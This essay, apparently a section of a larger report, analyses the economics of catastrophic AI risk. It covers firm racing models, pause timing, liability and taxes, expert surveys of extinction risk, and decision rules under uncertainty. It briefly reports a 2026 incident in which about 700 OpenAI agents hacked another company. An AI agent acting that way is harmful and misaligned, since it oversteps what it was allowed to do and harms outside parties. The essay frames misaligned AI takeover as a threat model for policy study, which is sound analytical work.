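A cap on the monthly hazard rate, which the AI Futures Project also proposes, gives less protection than it may seem to. In Gan's scenario, development can finish up to a year late, which means it can take 30 months. Over that time, a cap of 1% a month would allow a cumulative hazard of 0.3, or a risk of up to 26%. In the group's example, the cap is 1% for each company, so with three companies the risk could reach 59%. Gan uses a cap of 4.9% a month for the three together, which would allow a risk of 77%, slightly more than the risk at full speed.

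Actual risk can be far lower than the cap allows, because a company needs a great deal of safety knowledge to keep its most dangerous system under the cap, and that knowledge also lowers the risk before then. In the scenario, the final system's state risk without any safety knowledge is 57 times the cap, so it must be halved 5.8 times to get below the cap. A company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the risk every 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.

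Gan proposes a policy that learns first and then repeats the original development path.

- For 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research and develops nothing stronger.
- Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then it has four times as much. It can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.
- The other seven-eighths continue to work on safety until development ends in month 30.

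This keeps the hazard under the cap as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's central figure. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the central figure. Customers lose everything the company would have sold them in the first two years. Over five years they lose 13% of the value of its services, because most of that value comes after development is complete. A company that knew research was as productive as the central figure could learn for 7.5 months with a loss of only 4.1%, though it would then face an 8% risk.

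Like Houlden's pause, the policy helps only if the danger falls during the wait. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would add state risk without reducing any other risk. In Gan's scenario, limiting computing power enough to delay the end of development by a year would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their AI research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule delays development most when the systems are already dangerous.

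### How much rests on judgment

Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates, and other forecasters give much lower ones. The group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and the surveyed researchers' figure was 5% to 10%. Gan reran the scenario with lower starting risks and found that the policy needed the same level of research productivity.

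If every hazard were scaled down in proportion so that the risk at full speed was 10%, the learn-first policy would leave a risk of about 0.6%. It would then remove about 9 points of risk instead of 67, for the same loss of services. On Jones's numbers for γ = 2, people would give up more than a third of their lifetime consumption to remove a 10% risk of death, so losing 13% of the value of AI services over five years still looks small by comparison. This leaves out the medical and other gains that a slowdown would delay for people who aren't the company's customers.

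Two other assumptions favour the policy. Gan's main calculation assumes that the danger ends when development is complete, and that knowledge gained on early systems protects people equally well from later ones. If half of that knowledge did not carry over, learning first would require research to be more productive than the central figure. If the takeoff took 36 months instead of 18, the policy would give up 43% of five-year services.

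In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan concludes that whether slower development lowers or raises the total risk depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on people's preferences. Resolving disagreements about γ or the discount rate, which greatly affected the earlier calculations, therefore wouldn't settle the question. Evidence about safety research might settle it, for example by showing whether methods that work on one generation of systems still work on the next.

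### When a pause should come

Gan's condition for one more month of waiting is the same as one in Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. A month is worth taking if the danger it removes from the future exceeds the danger of standing still:

gain from a month = (share of later hazard that a month of research removes) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of the current system)

At the start of Gan's takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, a large gain. The gain shrinks as the systems get stronger, because more of the danger has passed and keeping the current system running is riskier, and it becomes negative after about month 16. The best time to pause is therefore the beginning, if knowledge carries over fully to later systems. A 12-month pause then, with all development computing power moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%.

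Bostrom considers a takeoff with several phases, in which a later pause can be worth more because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that today's models already make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan tests a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost. The best time to pause is then the ninth month, which lowers the risk from 75% to 27%. A pause at the start lowers it to 30%, so waiting nine months brings only a modest gain.

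People would also die during a delay, and Gan's measure of lost services leaves those deaths out. On Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years without superintelligence, about 2.5% of people would die during each year of delay and miss the longer life that superintelligence could bring. A one-year delay would then benefit people now alive only if it lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to below 18%, or from 5% to below 2.6%. If research lowered the risk as fast as in Gan's scenario, the best delay would be two years when the risk starts at 20% and one year when it starts at 5%. If the risk fell by only a tenth each year, a delay would barely break even at 20% and would leave people now alive worse off at 5%. Someone who counts future generations would wait much longer.

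A pause can also backfire because computing power keeps growing while development stops, so the company can advance faster when it resumes. Gan finds that this faster progress lowers the total risk if step risk is proportional to speed. An early 12-month pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything, because the company spends less time with its most dangerous systems. But if rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up can add more risk than the pause removed. The company avoids this if it follows its original path at the original speed, even though it could go faster.

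Gan's one-year limit on delay is also a forecast of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading companies stopped.

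## Why might companies and countries take more risk than society wants?

Jones's planner weighs everyone's welfare, and Gan's learn-first policy needs a regulator that every company obeys, but real developers decide separately. Each one keeps most of the gain from moving first but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision an externality. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river too much because the harm falls on people downstream.

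### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms could each deploy a powerful AI system, and the first to do so wins a prize worth 10. Deployment also carries a 6% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100. All the numbers are made up.

- A firm that considers only itself counts an expected loss of 6% of 100, or 6. The prize is larger, so it deploys.
- A planner who cares about both firms counts the loss twice, which makes 12. That is more than the prize, so the planner does not deploy.

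The firm accepts a risk of up to 10%, while a planner who counts only the two firms accepts up to 5%. A planner who also counted the rest of humanity would accept far less, because almost all the victims of a global disaster would be people outside the firms.

The gap grows when a firm expects its rival to deploy anyway, because waiting then gives up the prize without removing the danger. If q is the chance that the rival deploys when the firm waits, the firm's average payoff is −q × risk × 100 from waiting and 10 − risk × 100 from deploying. The firm therefore deploys whenever the risk is below 10% / (1 − q).

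| Chance that the rival deploys if the firm waits | Highest risk the firm accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% or more | any risk |

At a 6% risk, both firms rush to deploy. Each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to each, and both would do better if neither deployed. At a 20% risk, both wait if each is confident that the other will wait, but both rush if each thinks the other will probably deploy.

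All this assumes that one firm's deployment replaces the other's. Suppose instead that the firms would share the prize if both deployed, and that each deployment would add a separate 6% risk. The second firm would then gain 5 by deploying but add 5.64 to its expected loss, so it would stay out. "They would have done it anyway" is therefore a good excuse only if the rival would in fact have deployed and a second deployment would have added no danger.

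### Cutting safety to gain speed

Developers also choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started the formal study of this choice in 2016 with *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team picks a safety level, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and a higher level slows the team down. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

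Suppose two evenly matched teams take full precautions, and one of them could make sure of winning by accepting a 10% risk of disaster. Its own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival's success is also worth 0 to it, taking the risk raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.9, so it takes the risk. If its rival's success is worth 0.9, taking the risk lowers its expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.9, so it stays careful. But each team that cuts safety encourages the others to do the same.

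*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total budget is split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises. The paper also finds that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off as a result.

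The two-firm example roughly shows why. At a 3% risk, a race among n firms is worth 10/n − 3 to each, which is 2 for two firms, 0.33 for three and −0.5 for four. Once a fourth firm joins, the race is a loss for every firm, but none gains by leaving because the disaster would hit it anyway.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may rush, but may also hold back too long in the hope of learning for free from a rival's experiments. In their model, a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

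### When a bigger disaster no longer deters

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, models two players racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, C the cost of deploying it, p the chance of disaster and D the loss to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader = (1 − p)V − pD − C

follower = −pD

The expected loss, pD, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player therefore deploys as soon as (1 − p)V exceeds C, or equivalently V exceeds C/(1 − p), however bad the disaster would be. A player with no rival would wait until V also covered its own expected loss, and a planner would wait until V covered both players' expected losses. The table shows these thresholds for a 6% risk and a cost of 1.

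| Loss to each player, D | V at which a racing player deploys | V at which a player without a rival deploys | V at which a planner deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 64.9 | 128.7 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows with the size of the disaster. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not strike first can expect peace, and the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to start one.

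The players most afraid of disaster may even race hardest. Suppose a firm thinks its own system has a 6% risk of disaster and its rival's has a 10% risk. If the damage from a disaster, D, is 100, the firm expects to lose 7 by deploying first (6 from the risk plus the cost of 1) and 10 by letting its rival go first. It would therefore deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. If D is 1,000, the advantage of going first rises from 3 to 39. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as reasoning of this kind.

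If a firm is right that its rival is less safe and will not stop, it does reduce the danger by going first. But both firms can believe this about each other, and at most one can be right. Hurrying also leaves less time for safety research, the only thing that lowers the risk in Tan's model.

Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That goes further than the model supports, because the rival's deployment is a fixed assumption in it. This is the case in the bottom row of the first table, where q is 90% or more. In a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, which Tan cites, mutual restraint is stable once the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that study choose before the race begins. The disagreement is about whether a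 firm already in the race can still slow down, and whether its rival would respond.

### Rivals who can watch each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why firms might keep racing. In the model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the extra profit from advancing alone. If each finds out slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops falls behind long before its rival notices. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops.

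In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading AI is ahead of safety. Suppose racing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 50% a year, a rival's racing lowers it by 40%, and safety advances at half of full speed.

- If both race, profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, they grow by 5%. A danger below 5% a year is therefore too small to make the firms prefer pacing.
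- A firm whose rival is racing regardless gains 25 points of yearly growth by racing too. Slowing down alone pays only if the danger exceeds 25% a year.

Between 5% and 25%, the firms can settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety. Both would prefer to keep pace with safety, but if each expects the other to race, both race. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs.

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full AI speed | Only racing lasts if the yearly danger is below | Racing cannot last if the yearly danger is above |
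|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% |

So a bigger danger does deter these firms, unlike Tan's, because a firm that slows down can see whether its rival follows and speed up again if it does not. But it deters them less than society would want, because they count only their own lost profits. In the first row, a danger of 4% a year, which most people would find appalling, would not slow them. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader may keep racing at any of these levels of danger.

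Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies hide new systems until release, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers in the first row and a 15% discount rate, their formula implies that pacing lasts at a yearly danger of 8% only if each firm learns of the other's progress within about 17 months. At a yearly danger of 6%, the limit is about six months.

### Safety research that everyone can use

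Countries face a related problem when they pay for safety research, because a published method for making AI safe also protects those who paid nothing. Economists call it free-riding when people enjoy such a benefit and leave the cost to others.

Suppose a research programme costs $5 billion and lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in a million. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the programme is worth $3.4 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as high, so it is worth roughly $2.3 billion to the European Union's 450 million people. Neither would pay for it alone, although together they value it at $5.7 billion, even without counting its value to the rest of the world. If the programme cost $3 billion, the United States would gain even if it paid the full amount, so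 Europe would have a strong incentive to contribute nothing.

The calculations of what a country should spend on AI safety leave this out, because they treat the country as a single decision-maker. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroid defence, because AI also brings immediate profits. Those profits matter most to poorer countries, so if only rich countries held back, poorer ones could undo part of the benefit.

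### Why courts cannot charge the full price

The usual legal remedy for an externality is liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it might do will take as much care as society wants. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount gives it no further reason to take care.

Suppose a firm with $1 trillion in assets has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the accident would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 billion. The firm can lose at most its $1 trillion in assets, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. That loss would be the same if the accident killed ten times as many people, and after an extinction there would be no court to collect damages.

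Tan therefore proposes collecting the money in advance. A company would deposit funds with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond, whose holders lose their money if a specified event happens. The company would forfeit the deposit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Tan's formula sets the deposit at 2D, twice the loss to one player, but Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe.

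The required deposit looks too large for the mechanism that Tan describes. The formula assumes that the company loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 6% chance in the two-firm example. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the deposit, a deposit slightly above the prize's value of 10 is enough to stop the company. The harder problems are finding someone able to certify an advanced system and, as Tan says, a race in which the winner expects to dominate everyone else. A government or company that expects that much from winning may accept losing the deposit.

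### Taxes, insurance and agreements

The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm to others. In the two-firm example the tax is 6, which raises the firm's total expected cost to 12, the same as the planner's. If the firm thinks its rival will deploy anyway, its own expected loss no longer deters it, and the tax has to be 12 to have the same effect. The main objection is that the regulator has to estimate the risk to set the tax. The planner would want the firm to deploy at a 3% risk but not at 6%, so a regulator whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two can stop a good project or permit a bad one.

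Taxing or limiting computing power avoids the need for that estimate, but it can make AI less safe. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda say that when there are few firms, extra resources may make AI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. They suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, or funding a public project that puts safety first. Incumbents would also welcome subsidies and fewer competitors, which is a reason for suspicion when they propose such a policy.

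A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Insurers would then charge more for dangerous systems and have a reason to inspect them. This could work for accidents that an insurer can survive. For larger ones, the insurer has the same problem as the developer. It cannot pay out more than it owns, so it would set its premium as though losses could not exceed that amount.

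**Agreements.** If both firms in the example agree not to deploy, each gets 0 instead of −1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that, in the earlier takeoff scenario, a common speed rule binding all three racing companies would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Gan chose the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The result therefore shows how intense competition would have to be to explain an 18-month race, but it is not separate evidence that competition is the cause.

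An agreement that doesn't limit speed lowers the risk much less. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, even forcing every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Economists disagree about how rivals would respond if a single company voluntarily held back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the company's promise is credible. In Gan's scenario they slow down only partially.

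The main doubt about agreements is that each side gains by cheating, so they depend on inspection. According to Tan, inspection calms the race while everyone is far from the goal, but when it shows that one side is about to win, the other may deploy an unfinished system in desperation. Tan would combine inspection with a promise to share the winnings. With the numbers in the first row of Tan's table, the loser would need 46% of the prize to bring the racing threshold up to the planner's, and a winner powerful enough to dominate its rivals might not keep the promise.

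Countries would also have to join Gan's common rule, which delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a leader that followed the rule alone could lose its lead.

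## What can be decided when nobody knows the probability?

Taxes on risky AI, safety budgets and Jones's cutoffs all depend on a probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a one-in-ten chance of AI causing human extinction in the next ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The other available estimates are also opinions, so it matters how researchers collected them and what a government should do when they conflict.

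### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In 2023 it randomly gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers.

| Cause of the disaster in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
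|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. People asked about a disaster caused by losing control of AI gave higher numbers than people asked about one caused by AI advances in general, by more than chance would easily explain. Yet the first cannot be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster.

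AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% on the general question, double the 2023 figure. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three questions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

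About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and it analysed 1,580 answers. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at these venues. The answers were almost two years old when they were published. The researchers could not have taken into account an attack in summer 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked another company, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

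The Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that questions framed around extinction encourage alarming answers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Participants who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an excess of worried volunteers does not explain the result. Self-selection can matter a great deal in other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before a public event on AI risk at Harvard.

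The format of the answer is a more serious problem. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace says she knows of no other experiment with this result, and that people who have thought most about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Jones's calculations count deaths, so using the survey's figure in them probably overstates the relevant risk.

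Knowledge does not remove the disagreement either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety are the least concerned. Learning about the danger may raise concern, or concerned people may learn more. The same paper contrasts two computer scientists who are both familiar with the subject. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

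### Specialists and trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they debated with specialists from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 170 participants, about half of them superforecasters, answered 59 questions alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally with the other group. Most spent dozens of hours on the task.

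The specialists and superforecasters did not agree. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For extinction from AI, the 5th percentile of individual answers was one in a million or less, and the 95th was 37%. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

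In May and June 2026 the institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under different rates of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median answers.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

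Only the rapid row should be compared with very fast growth, because the slow scenario would not produce it. Combining the rows would require a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but a reader objected that the post had misreported the question.

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, against 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Estimates depend as much on the threshold for harm as on who is asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, but a financial loss of over $100 billion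 was enough to count as catastrophic.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved quickly, which is a weak guide to how well they can predict a unique event decades away. Specialists know more about AI, but some entered the field because they were already worried about it. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. These numbers are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence for choosing between 2% and 10%, and the results of most of the calculations depend on that difference.

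### Averaging the estimates

Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 4%. If someone's utility is 6 when humanity survives, as in Jones's example, their expected utility is 6 with no risk and 0.96 × 6 = 5.76 with a 4% risk. The average is 5.88, the same as for a known 2% risk. A person who maximises expected utility should therefore act as if the risk were 2%, even though the true figure is certainly not 2%.

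The rule applies to the total probability of a single gamble, and it can't be applied directly to an uncertain yearly hazard rate. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the chance of surviving 50 years is the average of 100% and 13%, or 56%. A steady rate of 2%, the average of the two, would give 36%. Each year of survival is evidence that the rate is zero, so the expected rate falls with time.

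People also go wrong by averaging the best policies instead of the risks. With the full cost of Jones's spending programme counted, a society that knew the risk was 4% should spend about 6% of GDP, and one that knew it was zero should spend nothing, which averages to 3%. But a society that cannot tell which is true should act on the average risk of 2%, and spend nothing, because that is below the break-even risk of 2.4%. The 8.1% that Jones found by averaging the best answers from his simulations has the same flaw. It is the average that societies would spend if each knew its own risk, but a society that does not know its risk has to choose one budget.

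When experts disagree, the decision can also depend on how their estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is 10%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product), gives 1.7%. Jones's cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 is 4.9%, so a planner would refuse the gamble using the first average and accept it using the second.

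The ordinary average suits a planner who thinks one group is right but cannot tell which. The geometric mean is better if both groups are reading the same evidence with some error, but a single forecast of exactly zero makes it zero, and seven people in the tournament gave one. The groups here seem to hold different views of how the world works, which favours the ordinary average, though they need not get equal weight. With a weight of w on the concerned group, the combined risk is 0.12% + w × 19.9%, so the planner refuses the gamble if that group has more than about a 24% chance of being right.

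Some economists object to combining people's beliefs at all, and others object to relying on agreement between people whose beliefs differ. An optimist with γ = 2 who puts the risk at 0.12% would build advanced AI. So would a pessimist who puts it at 20% but has nearly logarithmic utility, for whom the cutoff is 35%. If both accepted a risk of 10%, the optimist would oppose building it. Economists call agreement that depends on differing beliefs spurious unanimity, and Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues argued in 2004 that a planner need not be bound by it.

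### When no estimate seems trustworthy

Under deep uncertainty, there is no agreed probability for calculating an average outcome. People who prefer known odds to unknown ones are called ambiguity averse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes this from an aversion to the worst outcomes, which applies even when the odds are known. Someone averse to the worst outcomes might, for example, square the chance of a good outcome when weighing a decision. A 99% chance of survival then counts as about 98%, so a 1% risk weighs about as much as a 2% risk would for someone who doesn't make this adjustment.

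Economists have several rules for making decisions under ambiguity, and *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) treats the main ones as special cases of one framework. The table applies them to a planner who considers extinction risks of zero and 8% equally credible. With Jones's numbers for γ = 2 and 10% growth, welfare is 325 without AI, 341.7 with AI if humanity survives, and zero after extinction.

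| Rule | Known risk that would be judged equally bad | Build? (cutoff 4.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4% | yes |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, strength 10 | 4.8% | barely |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, strength 20 | 5.5% | no |
| Multiplier rule, M = 341.7 | 6.6% | no |
| Worst case (maxmin) | 8% | no |

Smooth ambiguity aversion works like ordinary risk aversion but applies to the expected welfare under each estimate instead of to consumption. Its strength plays the role that γ plays in risk aversion. Even a strength of 10 adds less than a point, because expected welfare differs by only 8% between the two estimates.

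The multiplier rule, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced, starts from a single best estimate but guards against its being wrong. It values a gamble at

−M × log E[e^(−U/M)]

where U is welfare, E is the average under the best estimate, and a small M means little trust in that estimate. The worst-case rule uses only the most pessimistic credible estimate, so everything depends on which estimates count as credible. If Yampolskiy's 99% counts, the planner acts on 99%.

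Mudekereza studies a planner who must combine the beliefs of many people and fears that all of them are mistaken. This planner adopts one person's belief as society's and never averages them, because a blend would have to change with each policy under discussion. The planner also regards a blend as a statistical artefact with less support than the beliefs it combines. In the AI example, this planner would act on zero or on 8%, but not on 4%.

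The February 2026 revision, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps this result and shows that averaging becomes possible again if people have different tastes and some of them share a belief. The planner then gives more weight to people who are more confident, meaning those who consider a narrower range of possibilities. This seems a poor guide for AI, because LeCun and Yampolskiy would both get more weight than someone who says the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The theorem describes what follows from a fear of error, but it does not establish whose belief a government should adopt.

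### Caution can point either way

The analysis so far has treated forgoing AI as the safe choice, with a welfare of 325 whatever happens. But a world without advanced AI also faces pandemics and nuclear war, and nobody knows those probabilities either. Suppose AI would remove these dangers. Under the worst-case rule, building AI is worth 0.92 × 341.7 = 314.3. Forgoing AI is worth the same if the risk of extinction from other causes could be as high as 3.3%, since 0.967 × 325 = 314.3. If that risk could be any higher, the same cautious rule favors building AI.

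Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics alone at 3% over a century, so the reversal doesn't depend on extreme numbers. But it holds only if AI removes those dangers, and AI might instead help someone design the pathogen. When both choices carry unknown risks, the worst-case rule favours whichever one has the less frightening story attached to it. Anyone who appeals to radical uncertainty, as the economist Tyler Cowen does in arguing for going ahead, therefore also has to argue which unknown is worse.

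It is more useful to compare policies by regret, the welfare lost by not having chosen the policy that turns out to be best. The econometrician Charles Manski has long studied rules that keep the largest possible regret small, and his *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* examines how planners can choose when consequences are highly uncertain. The next table adds a third option, waiting five years with ordinary growth while researchers find out whether the risk is zero or 8%.

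| Policy | Welfare if the risk is zero | Welfare if the risk is 8% | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 341.7 | 314.3 | 328.0 | 10.7 |
| Never build | 325 | 325 | 325 | 16.7 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 338.6 | 325 | 331.8 | 3.0 |

Waiting has the highest average and the smallest regret, and its worst case is as good as that of never building. People with very different attitudes to uncertainty could therefore agree to wait, but this depends on the research succeeding. If the five years of research produce no useful information, building afterwards is worse than building now, whether the risk is zero or 8%. Robust planning in this sense means choosing policies that do tolerably well under every credible estimate, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit does.

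Manski also recommends diversification when the effects of a treatment are unknown. A doctor could give each of two drugs to half the patients, which limits the damage if one is harmful and shows which works better. A government could diversify its safety research in the same way. Diversifying the use of AI protects people less, because a system that can kill everyone also endangers the half of the world that did not adopt it.

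### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging, named in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is an objection to any method that multiplies probabilities by stakes. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use secret powers to kill 10^20 people in some other world if you refuse. You put the chance that this is true at 1 in 10^15. The expected toll is still 100,000 lives, so by this method you should apparently pay. If you doubt the story more, the stranger can offset your doubt by naming a larger number of victims.

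One reply is that utility has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers for γ = 2, a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite wealth is worth less than a cent over a lifetime. But a ceiling on each person's utility does not limit how many people a threat can involve. Capping the total across people as well would mean that each extra death matters less when many people die, which is hard to accept.

Another reply is that bigger claims deserve more doubt, because few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 10^20 others. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, the expected loss stops growing. This seems the best reply to the mugger, who offers no evidence except the number. The dismal theorem similarly depends on how fast the probability of a disaster falls compared with how fast the loss from it rises.

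A simpler reply is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. The answer then depends on how people divide up a risk. An American's chance of dying in a car accident is about 0.1% a decade. Spread over 10,000 trips, that is one in 10 million per trip, so someone who applied the threshold to each trip would never wear a seat belt.

None of this is needed to take a 1% risk seriously. The household in the insurance example faced a 1% chance of ruin, and people buy insurance against less likely losses. A 1% chance of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths in the United States and 80 million worldwide, without counting future generations. The objection does apply to calculations that multiply a tiny change in risk by 10^14 future lives, and to anyone who would act on a danger from AI only because the stakes are vast.

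A version of the worry still applies to a single project. The $1 billion of safety spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. An air pollution rule that lowers each American's risk of death by the same amount would almost certainly save about 100 people. The AI programme would save everyone or, far more probably, nobody. A funder who wants to be confident of making a difference would choose the pollution rule, although both give each citizen the same protection. That preference is about the funder's own record of success and gives citizens no reason to value their safety differently.

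## What do popular economic commentators say about AI catastrophe?

Most people who follow economics read columns, blogs and newsletters, and never read a model of extinction risk. Whether they ever see a probability or a price for AI catastrophe depends on the writers they read. Andrew Leigh, in his Australian Treasury lecture, says economists have "largely neglected" the risk of extinction. A small sample gives a rough test of whether that is true of economists and economic writers with large audiences.

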